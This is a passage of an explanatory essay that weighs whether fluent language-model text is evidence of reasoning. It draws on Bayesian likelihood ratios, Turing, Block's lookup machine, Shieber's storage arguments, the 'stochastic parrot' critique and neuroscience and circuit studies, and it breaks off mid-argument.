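# Whether fluent language model output is evidence that reasoning has taken place

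## What it means for text to be evidence of reasoning

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text in response to text and commonly give reasons for their conclusions. The text is easy to read, and the reasons usually fit together. When a person writes such text, it is some evidence that the person reasoned about the subject. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it is the same evidence of reasoning when a model generates it. The answer matters to anyone who relies on generated text to refuse a loan or choose a treatment.

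Here, *reasoning* means a process that moves from premises or evidence to a conclusion because they support it. What else it requires is disputed. *Expression* means producing words that state or display reasons, whether or not those reasons led to the conclusion. Either can happen without the other. An accountant can work out a tax bill without writing down any steps, and a press officer can fluently defend a decision that someone else made for reasons she has never heard.

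### How a language model writes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the program then picks one. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of picking. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling, which is more common, draws a token at random in line with the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how likely it is to draw less probable tokens.

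The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's input, M is the model and ⊕ means "followed by". Only the text carries information from one round to the next. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word before each reset. Such a person would jot down intermediate results, perhaps in a private shorthand, and do a good deal of work that never reached the board. Somebody reading the board afterwards could easily misunderstand it. (Some newer designs, such as diffusion models, depart from this scheme, but the mainstream ones follow it.)

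The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, have it predict each next token, and adjust its internal settings to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. People wrote most of the text, and in it they argue, prove things and make excuses. A model that predicts this text well has therefore learned what arguments look like, including the kind of clause that follows "because".

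In post-training, the next stage, developers often begin by training the model further on worked solutions written by people. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a reward. In one version, the reward is based on human preference. People rank solutions for quality and logical coherence, and a second model is trained to predict the rankings and supply the reward automatically (Kempt and Lavie, 2026, *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*). This method favours answers that seem well reasoned to raters, which need not be the answers that good reasoning would produce. In the other version, a program checks the output, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or running code against tests.

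What the industry calls reasoning models rely mainly on checkable rewards. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* traces their history to 2022, when researchers noticed that models solved simple logic and mathematics problems better if the prompt contained worked examples or just asked for step-by-step thinking. The text of the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer is called a *chain of thought*. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first model trained to produce a long one without being asked. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic withhold the raw chains, so outsiders can often inspect only a rewritten summary of a leading model's steps.

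*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually full account of such training. For an early version, R1-Zero, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the steps were placed between the right markers, but not on what the steps contained. Accuracy on the problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the steps were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable and the model slightly less accurate. Mixed language is only one way text can be hard to read, but in this case readable text and correct answers came from different rewards. A later round of training added a reward for helpfulness, which DeepSeek applied only to the final summary to interfere as little as possible with the steps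 before it.

### Fluent, coherent and correct

Readers confuse several qualities that a text can have independently of one another. *Surface fluency* means that the wording is grammatical, well styled and easy to read. *Coherence* means that the parts of a text fit together and stay consistent throughout, so that a figure given on page two is the same on page nine. *Correctness* means that the text matches the facts, or that an answer is the right one for the question.

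The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the gap with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. It said that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee, that people keep sugar on a high shelf and crush it into the drink, and that the cube stays dry until somebody drops it in. The explanation is fluent, and it is coherent because each part supports the same conclusion, but the answer is wrong.

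A reasoning model given the same riddle considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly settled on the coffee bean. Its chain of thought is the messier of the two texts. At one point it treats the pencil and the candle as good fits because being up high and being drowned are not important to them, which is a reason to reject both. These are single examples adapted from real responses, so they don't show how often either thing happens, but they do show that a wrong answer can come with a tidy defence and a right answer with a muddled one.

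### The process, the display and the afterthought

"Reasoning" also has several meanings, which a loan refusal can help distinguish. Suppose a lender has a rule against lending to anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income. An applicant whose payments are 46% of income receives a letter saying that the lender refused the loan because those payments were too high.

The loan officer may have computed the 46%, compared it with the limit and refused the loan for that reason. This is reasoning as a process, and it would have taken place even if nobody had written a letter. The letter is a display of that reasoning, and it is also *faithful*, researchers' term for an explanation that reflects what caused the answer. A clerk who had never seen the application could have typed the same faithful letter from the officer's notes.

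Alternatively, the officer may have disliked the applicant's address, decided to refuse, and then searched the file for an acceptable reason. The letter is then a *rationalisation*, a justification written for a conclusion reached in some other way. It could be identical to the honest letter. The applicant really is at 46%, and the rule really does forbid the loan. The letter is false only in saying that this is why the officer refused, and rereading it can't reveal that.

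American credit regulation already makes this distinction. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on credit notices, requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a more sensible reason that played no part in the decision does not comply. If a scoring system marked an applicant down for the age of their car, the lender must say so, even if nobody can see how it relates to creditworthiness. If a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to the parts of the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed.

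Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason someone holds it the *basing relation*. Bondy and Carter point out in *Well-Founded Belief* that people often have good reasons for a belief but hold it for bad ones. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says the most common analysis is that the reason causes the belief, though some philosophers instead require the person to believe that the reason is a good one. Causal analyses treat reasons and beliefs as a person's mental states, and it is contested whether a language model has such states. One can still ask what in a model's computation caused its answer and whether the stated reasons correspond to that cause.

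Whether a text comes before or after the answer does not settle whether it is reasoning or rationalisation. The computation may already favour one answer before the first step of a chain of thought appears, in which case the steps do not decide the answer. Experiments have tested for this. An explanation that a user asks for afterwards may happen to be accurate. Levy and colleagues therefore distinguish two descriptions of a chain. As *reasoning tokens*, it is a string that the model takes as input and that helps determine what comes next. As *reasoning text*, it is the same string as a reader of English understands it. The tokens can help produce the answer even when the text gives a misleading account of how they do so.

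Much of the research literature uses the word "reasoning" less carefully. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) traces the word through a decade of influential papers and concludes that it has come to describe the format of a model's output instead of a logical process. A claim that a model "reasons" may then mean only that it writes out steps, which is not in dispute.

### When an observation counts as evidence

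Whether polished text is evidence of reasoning depends on a comparison. Let R be the hypothesis that a reasoning process produced a text, and T the observation that the text is a polished argument. The odds form of Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives

P(R | T) / P(not R | T) = ( P(T | R) / P(T | not R) ) × ( P(R) / P(not R) )

where P(T | R) is the probability of seeing such a text if R is true. On the left are the *posterior odds*, the odds on reasoning once one has read the text. On the far right are the *prior odds*, from before. The term between them is the *likelihood ratio*: how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The evidence enters nowhere else. Likelihood ratios carry its "full import", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*.

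The following numbers are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose a human author who has reasoned about a question produces a polished argument with probability 0.9. An author who has not reasoned about it can still bluff or copy from someone who has, but most people find that hard, so suppose the probability is 0.3. The ratio of the two probabilities is 3. If a model produces a polished argument with probability 0.98 when it has reasoned and 0.95 when it has not, the ratio is about 1.03.

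| Author (invented numbers) | Likelihood ratio | Prior of 20% becomes | Prior of 50% becomes | Prior of 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 | 43% | 75% | 92% |
| Model | 0.98 / 0.95 ≈ 1.03 | 20.5% | 51% | 80.5% |

The model reliably produces polished arguments whether or not it has reasoned, so their polish doesn't indicate whether it has. The same page can be decent evidence of reasoning from one author and nearly worthless from another, because the chances of producing it with and without reasoning depend on who or what wrote it and under what conditions.

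Each additional page from the model adds little evidence of reasoning. Likelihood ratios from independent observations multiply, so with these numbers it would take about 35 independent pages from the model to match one page from the human. The pages are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that can write one polished argument without reasoning can write the other 34 the same way.

A ratio of 1.03 barely changes the probability that reasoning took place, so someone who had good grounds for an 80% prior should still be at about 80%. Polished text would be evidence against reasoning only if it were more probable without reasoning than with it, which would put the ratio below 1. The fact that a model could have written the text without reasoning does not show that it did.

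A lack of polish can be stronger evidence about whether a model has reasoned than polish is. On the invented figures, a model fails to produce a polished argument 2% of the time if it has reasoned and 5% if it has not. That likelihood ratio of 0.4 lowers the probability that it has reasoned from 50% to 29%. This would not hold for every kind of text, since R1-Zero's chains of thought read badly even as its answers improved.

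### Where people disagree

People who disagree about this would put different numbers into the formula, and some of them would also define R differently. Højer finds that the usual definitions require something like logical and systematic thinking, argues that training a model to predict tokens enforces no logical rules, and would prefer to call what models do "inference". Kempt and Lavie hold that imitating a person who thinks aloud, then testing and revising the result, is itself a form of reasoning, though a brittle one that lacks common sense and any grounding in experience. If they are right, a chain of thought that a model uses in this way is part of the reasoning, so whether it is a *sign* of reasoning is somewhat the wrong question. Their argument doesn't show that a justification added after the answer is also part of the reasoning.

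People also disagree about how easily such text can arise without reasoning, which is the denominator of the ratio. Floridi and colleagues think it arises very easily, because models learn from writing that already sets out people's inferences. They argue that a request for step-by-step thinking triggers a style of output that mimics this writing. Their argument is most convincing for familiar material. Reasons for refusing a loan must appear many thousands of times in the training text, but an argument on a question nobody has written about does not, so a single estimate for all polished text probably hides wide variation between topics.

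Observations other than fluency can also be evidence of reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that he suspects models do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would. Both agree that the models produce impressive results, including OpenAI's solution in May 2026 of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Neither man bases his view on how well the output reads. Correct answers to new problems have their own likelihood ratio, separate from that of good prose, and so does the effect of tampering with a chain of thought or with the input. For the loan, one could resubmit the application with the debt payments at 35% of income and everything else unchanged, and see whether it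 is still refused.

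## The case that coherent language is evidence of reasoning

One old test for reason is to change what one tells a system and see whether its answer changes appropriately. René Descartes proposed a version of it in 1637, in his *Discourse on Method*, where he asked how anyone could tell people from machines that looked and moved exactly like them. He thought such a machine might utter words, and even words that fitted what happened to it, such as asking what we wanted when touched in one place and crying out in pain when touched in another. But he thought it could never arrange words in new ways to reply to whatever anyone said to it, which even the dullest person can do.

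His reason was partly that a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each thing it does, whereas reason is a "universal instrument", useful on every occasion. Descartes thought it practically impossible for one machine to hold enough arrangements to deal with everything that comes up in life. He did not count merely producing words or skill at a single task as evidence of reason, since magpies and parrots produce words without showing that they understand, and a clock keeps time better than a person can.

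Descartes concluded that reason cannot come from matter. He was wrong about what machines can do, since chatbots now reply to whatever people type. One therefore has to give up either his test, which treats such replies as evidence of reason, or his view that machines lack reason. Those who hold that coherent language is evidence of reasoning keep the test and give up the view.

### Turing's game and other minds

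The mathematician Alan Turing turned the idea into a procedure, and Daniel Dennett suggests in his foreword to Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008) that he may have borrowed it from Descartes. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because settling the question by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes Turing's forecast that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

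The interrogator may ask about anything and follow up on the answers. Turing compared this to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it by rote.

Turing also answered critics who said that words prove nothing unless conscious thought lies behind them. By that standard, he replied, you could be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. Nobody applies this standard to other people. We follow what Turing called a "polite convention" that everyone thinks, and we find out whether someone has thought about a particular question by asking them and listening to the answer. If a machine's replies hold up under the same questioning, demanding further proof from the machine alone looks like a double standard.

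One objection is that we don't judge people by their words alone. According to *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, a New Atlantis essay critical of the test, we tie our idea of a thinking being first to human appearance and only then to "coherence of response". We have reasons for this besides prejudice. Before a stranger speaks, I know that she has a brain like mine, which raises the prior probability that she reasons. I also know that she can't have read more than a tiny fraction of what people have written, which lowers the chance that she could answer well without reasoning. Neither consideration applies to a language model, which has no brain and has been trained on far more text than a person could read.

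Biology can't be essential, though. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asks us to imagine Martians who learn our languages, trade with us and write for our journals, and who then turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they were never intelligent. This concession is notable because Block also made the best-known argument against Turing's test. But the Martians are an easier case than a language model, because nobody has trained them to predict what a person would write next. The argument from other minds establishes that conversation counts as evidence for machines as well as for people, but not that the evidence is equally strong for both.

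### Block's lookup machine

Block argues against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. He describes a machine that has this conversational capacity but, he argues, no intelligence.

1. Fix the length of the conversation at, say, an hour. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous.
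2. From all of these, a team of programmers picks out every conversation in which the second speaker's lines are sensible. To keep the lines consistent, they might give the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. The programmers store the chosen conversations in the machine.
4. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
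5. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints the fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it in. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't learn from them how well he plays. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

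Block's example only partly undermines the use of text as evidence of reasoning. Aunt Bertha's replies make sense because somebody worked out what she would say. A reader who inferred from the transcript that reasoning had taken place would be right, and would be wrong only in attributing it to the machine. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, with no reasoning anywhere, but someone reading a letter can ignore that possibility. Where the reasoning happened does matter in practice, because some of the sense in a model's output may likewise come from people who reasoned when they wrote its training text, but none of them was reasoning about the loan applicant whose letter the model is now writing.

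### How large the table would be

Block raises the question of size himself. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Suppose that only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure Block calls utterly arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. The number of conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms.

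The programmers can save space by storing the conversations as a branching tree in which only the interrogator has alternatives, since the machine needs only one reply to each remark. If the interrogator contributes 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree has (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. This halves the exponent, but the machine is still impractical. In general, if the interrogator can choose among N remarks at each turn, a table that covers k turns needs about Nᵏ entries, so each further turn multiplies its size by N.

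Block replies that none of this matters, because a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible. That seems right for definitions, but it doesn't apply to evidence. The likelihood ratio depends on how probable a sensible conversation is if no reasoning produced it, and a machine that could never exist doesn't raise that probability.

### Shieber's reply

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle and asks how long a conversation a memorising machine could sustain in the physical universe. He starts from the smallest length at which physics allows information to be stored, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Storing it more finely would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. One bit in every cube with sides of that length gives 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the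 universe that could affect us is at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it can hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰ to be generous.

A conversation that contains b bits of information can go 2ᵇ different ways. A store of S bits can therefore cover conversations of only about log₂ S bits, or about 670 bits if S is 10²⁰⁰. English carries roughly one bit per character, allowing for its predictability, so 670 bits is about 140 words. At a normal speaking rate, a memorising machine the size of the universe would run out of replies in under a minute. Even if Shieber had underestimated the storage by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the machine would run out after 800 words.

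Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the calculation by accounting for the time the machine needs to fetch each reply. No signal travels faster than light, so in a conversation that lasts seconds, the machine can't retrieve replies from the distant parts of a universe-sized store in time. This reduces the usable store and therefore the length of conversation the machine can handle.

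| Memorising machine | Longest conversation it could sustain |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, ignoring signal time | 36.6 seconds |
| Ten times that radius, ignoring signal time | 37.2 seconds |
| Largest useful size once signals need time to travel | 27.1 seconds |
| The same, with storage limited by surface area, as work on quantum gravity implies | 18.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

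The figures vary so little because doubling the store adds one bit of conversation, or about 0.06 seconds. The same arithmetic applies to machines people can build. If a language model takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, a lookup machine of the same size would run out after about nine words, because the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 43. A model that keeps up an hour's conversation on subjects the user chooses therefore isn't looking up the conversation.

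A machine could still pass by luck if the interrogator happened to ask questions it could handle. Shieber deals with this by treating the test as a random sample of all possible conversations. If a machine can respond sensibly in no more than half of them, the probability that it does so in more than three quarters of k sampled conversations is less than e^(−k/16). This is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that passes repeatedly almost certainly has a general ability to respond sensibly, which it can't have got by memorising.

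Shieber claims to have removed Block's objection, but he does not claim to have proved that a machine that passes the test is intelligent, and he allows that some other objection might succeed.

### What kind of general process

Block considers an amended definition on which the machine must also avoid this explosion in size. He says that anyone who adopts it has conceded his main point, since the definition now refers to what goes on inside the machine. Shieber can accept that, because he agrees with Block that the internal process matters. They disagree about whether a conversation can reveal it. Shieber has shown that a conversation can rule out one process, and the next question is how many others remain possible.

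Block is vague about what the lookup machine lacks. He calls it "richness" of information processing, suggests that it may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and says he wishes he could say more. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the machine obviously lacks anything. If somebody had a working computer model of a human mind, standard techniques for speeding up programs could in principle convert it into a table automatically, without programmers writing Aunt Bertha's lines. McDermott argues that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit the original program with. I find this hard to believe of a table that only matches strings, but his argument undermines the assumption that a simple final step shows the whole system to be mindless.

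A more promising suggestion, which McDermott attributes to Dowe and Hájek, is to require that the program be small for what it can do. It would then have to *compress* its information about the world into much less space than a list would need. Language models plausibly meet this requirement. Predicting text is nearly the same task as compressing it, because a standard coding scheme can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Better predictions therefore produce shorter codes.

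Whether compression is enough depends on what the program has to get right. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers has about 10²⁰ entries, while the method children learn at school fits on half a page. A small program that gets every sum right must contain that method or something equivalent to it. But a program that only has to produce plausible sums, with the right number of digits and the right last digit, can use a much simpler method. Producing prose is usually closer to producing plausible sums. A model could capture the many regularities of vocabulary, order and tone in argumentative writing well while doing much worse at capturing which statements support which. File-compression software, for example, shortens essays by finding repeated strings, without following the argument.

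Many kinds of machine could therefore fall between a lookup table and a reasoner. Block proposed one in 1981, a hybrid with a modest number of stored conversations and some conversational tricks, meant to converse only as well as an ordinary, distractible person. Subbarao Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is a present-day candidate. He told Quanta Magazine that a model need not learn a general reasoning procedure if it has absorbed enough examples of what the steps look like to imitate them and assemble a plausible result. Shieber's calculation does not apply to either proposal, because both allow the machine to build new replies from old parts.

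If a language model only stitches together pieces of text, it still has to combine them so that each reply fits everything said so far, even when some of it has never been said before. The more reliably it does this on unfamiliar material, the less difference there is between "stitching together" and working out the answer. Correct solutions to open mathematical problems support the same point, though they are a different kind of evidence from good prose.

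### Imitating thought until it works

Kempt and Lavie would call the search for a further ingredient a mistake. They define reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and hold that it can be "purely behavioral". Unlike a parrot, a model that thinks aloud and goes back when a step fails is learning something from its own words. They also cite a mathematical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can solve a strictly larger class of problems if it may write intermediate steps than if it must answer at once. Writing the steps can therefore help a model solve a problem, whatever they mean to a reader.

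Kempt and Lavie also argue from how people reason. Children pick up much of their reasoning by copying others, long before they can explain why it works, and adults solve practical problems with rules of thumb whose principles they never learnt. Kempt and Lavie think it odd to hold a machine to the standard of Aristotle or Newton when most people would not meet it most of the time.

Kempt and Lavie discuss an opposing argument by Felin and Holweg, who distinguish computation from causal reasoning. Felin and Holweg argue that people can use their theories of how the world works to rule out some events, however often similar sentences occur together, while a system trained on text has only the sentences. Kempt and Lavie accept much of this, but they think it explains why machine reasoning goes wrong and doesn't show that machines aren't reasoning.

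They concede that, without common sense, a model can treat two problems the same way when they have similar wording but different causes. They also concede that it makes mistakes on badly formed inputs, and that one wrong step can carry through to the answer. They acknowledge that on questions about human behaviour or practical know-how, the result may look logical but be "incredibly off the mark". Finally, they decline to infer that a model has a theory of mind, meaning a grasp of what others believe and want, from its success at tasks that involve persuading people.

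The brittleness is a problem for their case because it does little to distinguish a reasoner without common sense from a system that retrieves roughly similar text. Both should fail when a familiar problem comes with an unfamiliar twist. Their definition also depends heavily on the phrase "one's own". Block's machine solves problems too, so they have to explain why its solutions aren't its own. The natural answer is that it never tests anything, though its programmers could have stored a reply in which Aunt Bertha says "no, wait, that can't be right" and corrects herself, because people do talk like that. A written correction counts as testing and revising only if something in the process found the fault and changed course because of it.

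### Which texts the argument covers

Surface fluency plays almost no part in these arguments. Descartes denied that parrots reason even though they can pronounce words. Shieber's calculation depends on the enormous number of things an interrogator might say next, and the machine gets credit for replies that fit the questions, however plainly worded. A single polished page offers no such variety. A system that does no reasoning could easily produce a loan refusal, for example, because these letters are often shorter than 140 words and deal with one of a few standard grounds. Lenders were filling in templates for them long before language models existed.

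A long exchange is better evidence of reasoning than a single letter, if the person judging it chooses the questions. They could ask the system that wrote the letter what would happen if the applicant paid off the car, whether a joint application would count both incomes, and how its answer is consistent with something it said twenty minutes earlier. Templates can't easily produce replies that stay consistent through an hour of such questions, and the replies are stronger evidence the less the questions resemble the training text.

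Reading someone else's exchange with a system is weaker evidence than questioning the system yourself. Shieber points out that a transcript can convince the person who asked the questions but prove nothing to anyone else, because an outsider can't know whether the questioner kept to topics the system was known to handle. Researchers call a demonstration limited in this way a "cooked demo". An organisation that buys a model based on the seller's sample conversations is in the outsider's position until it asks its own questions.

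Even first-hand questioning tests whether someone has an ability, not whether they used it in a particular case. Shieber compares two views of intelligence: it could be like a cold, whose symptoms someone can fake without having the underlying cause, or like fluency in Italian, which nobody can fake by speaking perfect Italian for an hour. The ability to reason may well be like fluency in Italian, but whether a particular conclusion came from particular reasons is more like whether someone has a cold, since all the signs can be present without the cause. The loan officer who refused an applicant because of the address could easily pass Turing's test, and could defend the 46% figure for as long as anyone asked about it.

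## The case that fluency shows only skill with language

Sceptics about machine reasoning make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a model could have written a fluent argument without reasoning, so its fluency is very weak evidence of reasoning. In the odds formula, this claim raises the probability of fluent text given no reasoning, which brings the likelihood ratio close to 1. The second is that models do not reason at all, which means the odds of reasoning were already low before anyone read the text. One can accept the first claim without taking a position on the second. Most of the well-known arguments support the first claim much better than the second, including some whose authors assert both.

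### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about learning language from text alone. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

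The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can reply with general praise, because B used to say that kind of thing. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help her.

Bender and Koller took meaning to be a relation between words and what a speaker uses them to do or talk about, which usually lies outside language. The octopus encounters only the words. Cognitive World's *Large Language Models* quotes their conclusion that "meaning cannot be learned from form alone". In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues made a similar point by calling language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that a model combines pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. They also argued that when the result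 seems coherent, it is because readers supply the sense, as they habitually do with any text in a language they know.

A's plea for help with the bear was a poor choice of test. Bender and Koller got useless replies when they tried it on GPT-2, a 2019 model, but today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. One can answer that the chatbots' training text contains a great deal about bears and sticks, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. The argument about meaning then still holds, but there is no obvious message that would expose the octopus. Many current models also learn from images and from whether their code runs, so they no longer learn from form alone.

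Even if the argument is sound, it concerns meaning, and some reasoning doesn't depend on knowing what words refer to. Anyone told that all blickets are wugs and that Tam is a blicket can conclude that Tam is a wug. A system with no idea what a debt is could still compare 46% with a limit of 40% and refuse the loan for that reason. It would be worse at noticing that the applicant's stated income was absurd for her job. The octopus argument is a reason not to treat fluent text as evidence that its author understands the subject, but it doesn't show that no inference took place.

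### Language and thought in the brain

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald, Blank and colleagues base their argument on neuroscience. They distinguish *formal* linguistic competence, getting the form of language right, from *functional* competence, using language to do things in the world. Formal competence includes knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" needs a plural verb even though the singular "bedroom" is closer to the verb. Functional competence also draws on abilities that aren't specific to language, such as logic, knowledge of the world and a sense of what other people are thinking.

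A model can be skilled with language and still reason poorly. Some models correctly handled the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble inferring from it that if the syntax is better, so is the semantics. Mahowald and colleagues say it is a fallacy to infer thought from good language, and also to infer a poor command of language from poor thinking.

The first source of evidence is brain imaging. Researchers locate a person's language network by finding the areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words, then give the person other tasks in the scanner. The network responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. Those tasks engage a different set of regions, the multiple demand network. Patients with more damage to that network do worse on tests of fluid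 intelligence.

The second source of evidence is people with brain damage. Global aphasia destroys nearly all of a person's language, yet some people who have it can still play chess, do sums and reason about cause and effect. The New York Times (2024) describes people with aphasia who saw 123 followed by 321 and recognised that 654 should follow 456. Conversely, people with semantic dementia can still speak but lose knowledge of the world. They may not know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when the question uses pictures. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) calls this two-way separation a double dissociation.

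The aphasic chess player shows that someone can think without language, so a lack of words is poor evidence of a lack of thought. But sceptics about language models need an example of the converse, fluent language without thought. Semantic dementia is only a partial example, because these patients lose knowledge, and a person can reason well from very little knowledge.

Wernicke's aphasia looks like a better example. People who have it often speak easily and at length but make little sense, and they struggle to understand others. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports how patients with aphasia did on a card-sorting task that requires working out a hidden rule. Of all the patients, 70% completed at least two of the six categories, but everyone with Wernicke's aphasia or a similarly severe loss of comprehension completed one or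 none. On a second task, arranging pictures, one person with Wernicke's aphasia scored 70% and the other three were among the ten worst performers. Many patients whose main difficulty was grammar did well on both tasks.

This result counts against a clean separation of language from reasoning, since people who had lost the meanings of words mostly reasoned badly too. The paper's own conclusion is the narrower one that *grammar* and reasoning are independent. But sceptics can also cite these patients as an example of fluent speech combined with poor reasoning. Language models produce text that is both fluent and coherent, whereas these patients' speech is rarely coherent, so the clinical evidence separates reasoning from surface fluency much better than it separates reasoning from coherence.

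### Whether models divide the same way

A separation in the human brain need not exist in a language model, which has a different structure and learns differently. Mahowald and colleagues based their conclusion about models on test results, which showed near-human formal competence and patchy functional competence. Much of the evidence on functional competence is now out of date. They noted, for example, that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones, and OpenAI has since used a model to solve the unit distance problem.

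GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences years before any model could do arithmetic reliably, so fluent systems with very little ability to reason have existed. This history still supports the sceptics' first claim, and more directly than any brain scan does. It doesn't support their second claim, which Mahowald and colleagues don't make. They say that text contains so much information about the world that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence.

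Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for the division between formal and functional mechanisms inside five models. For each of five formal and five functional tasks, they found the model's *circuit*, the smallest part of its network that can do the task alone. To test a circuit for verb agreement, for example, a researcher gives the model "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and replaces the activity everywhere outside the circuit with activity recorded from "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". If the model still answers "are", the circuit is enough to do the task.

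Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits in two ways and got different results. Circuits for formal tasks shared few parts with circuits for functional tasks, as one would expect if the model were divided like the brain. But the formal circuits also shared few parts with each other, so they did not form a single language network like the one Mahowald and colleagues describe in people. When Hanna and colleagues tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task, both formal and functional circuits did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type.

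So these models have some division of labour, though it differs from the human one. Neither result shows whether the functional circuits reason. A separate circuit could implement a shortcut instead of reasoning, and a system that used the same parts for grammar and logic could still do the logic properly. Hanna and colleagues cite critics who think the brain evidence relies too heavily on one kind of imaging, and others who doubt that formal and functional language use can be separated at all.

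### Twenty-three models and a matching system

If fluency and reasoning are separate skills, models that write better shouldn't necessarily do better on a task that needs analysis. *From Output to Process* (Morozumi and Hayashi, KICSS 2025) tested this on 23 models. Each model read a description of CrossConnect, a real system that had paired up 28 people for a television broadcaster, and listed 25 things that might go wrong with it. Each did this three times, which produced 1,725 scenarios. A scenario counted as a hit if it matched an incident in the project's records, such as a bug that left some participants with few or no partners.

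Llama 4 Maverick Turbo had the highest hit rate, at 58.2% of its scenarios, and o4-mini had the lowest, at 9.3%. Morozumi and Hayashi also measured the variety of each model's vocabulary, the grammatical complexity of its sentences and how often it used technical terms from a list of 45. They report no meaningful correlation between any of these measures and the hit rate, and conclude that writing fluently is independent of reasoning well about a system's risks.

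Their own figures for each model only partly support this.

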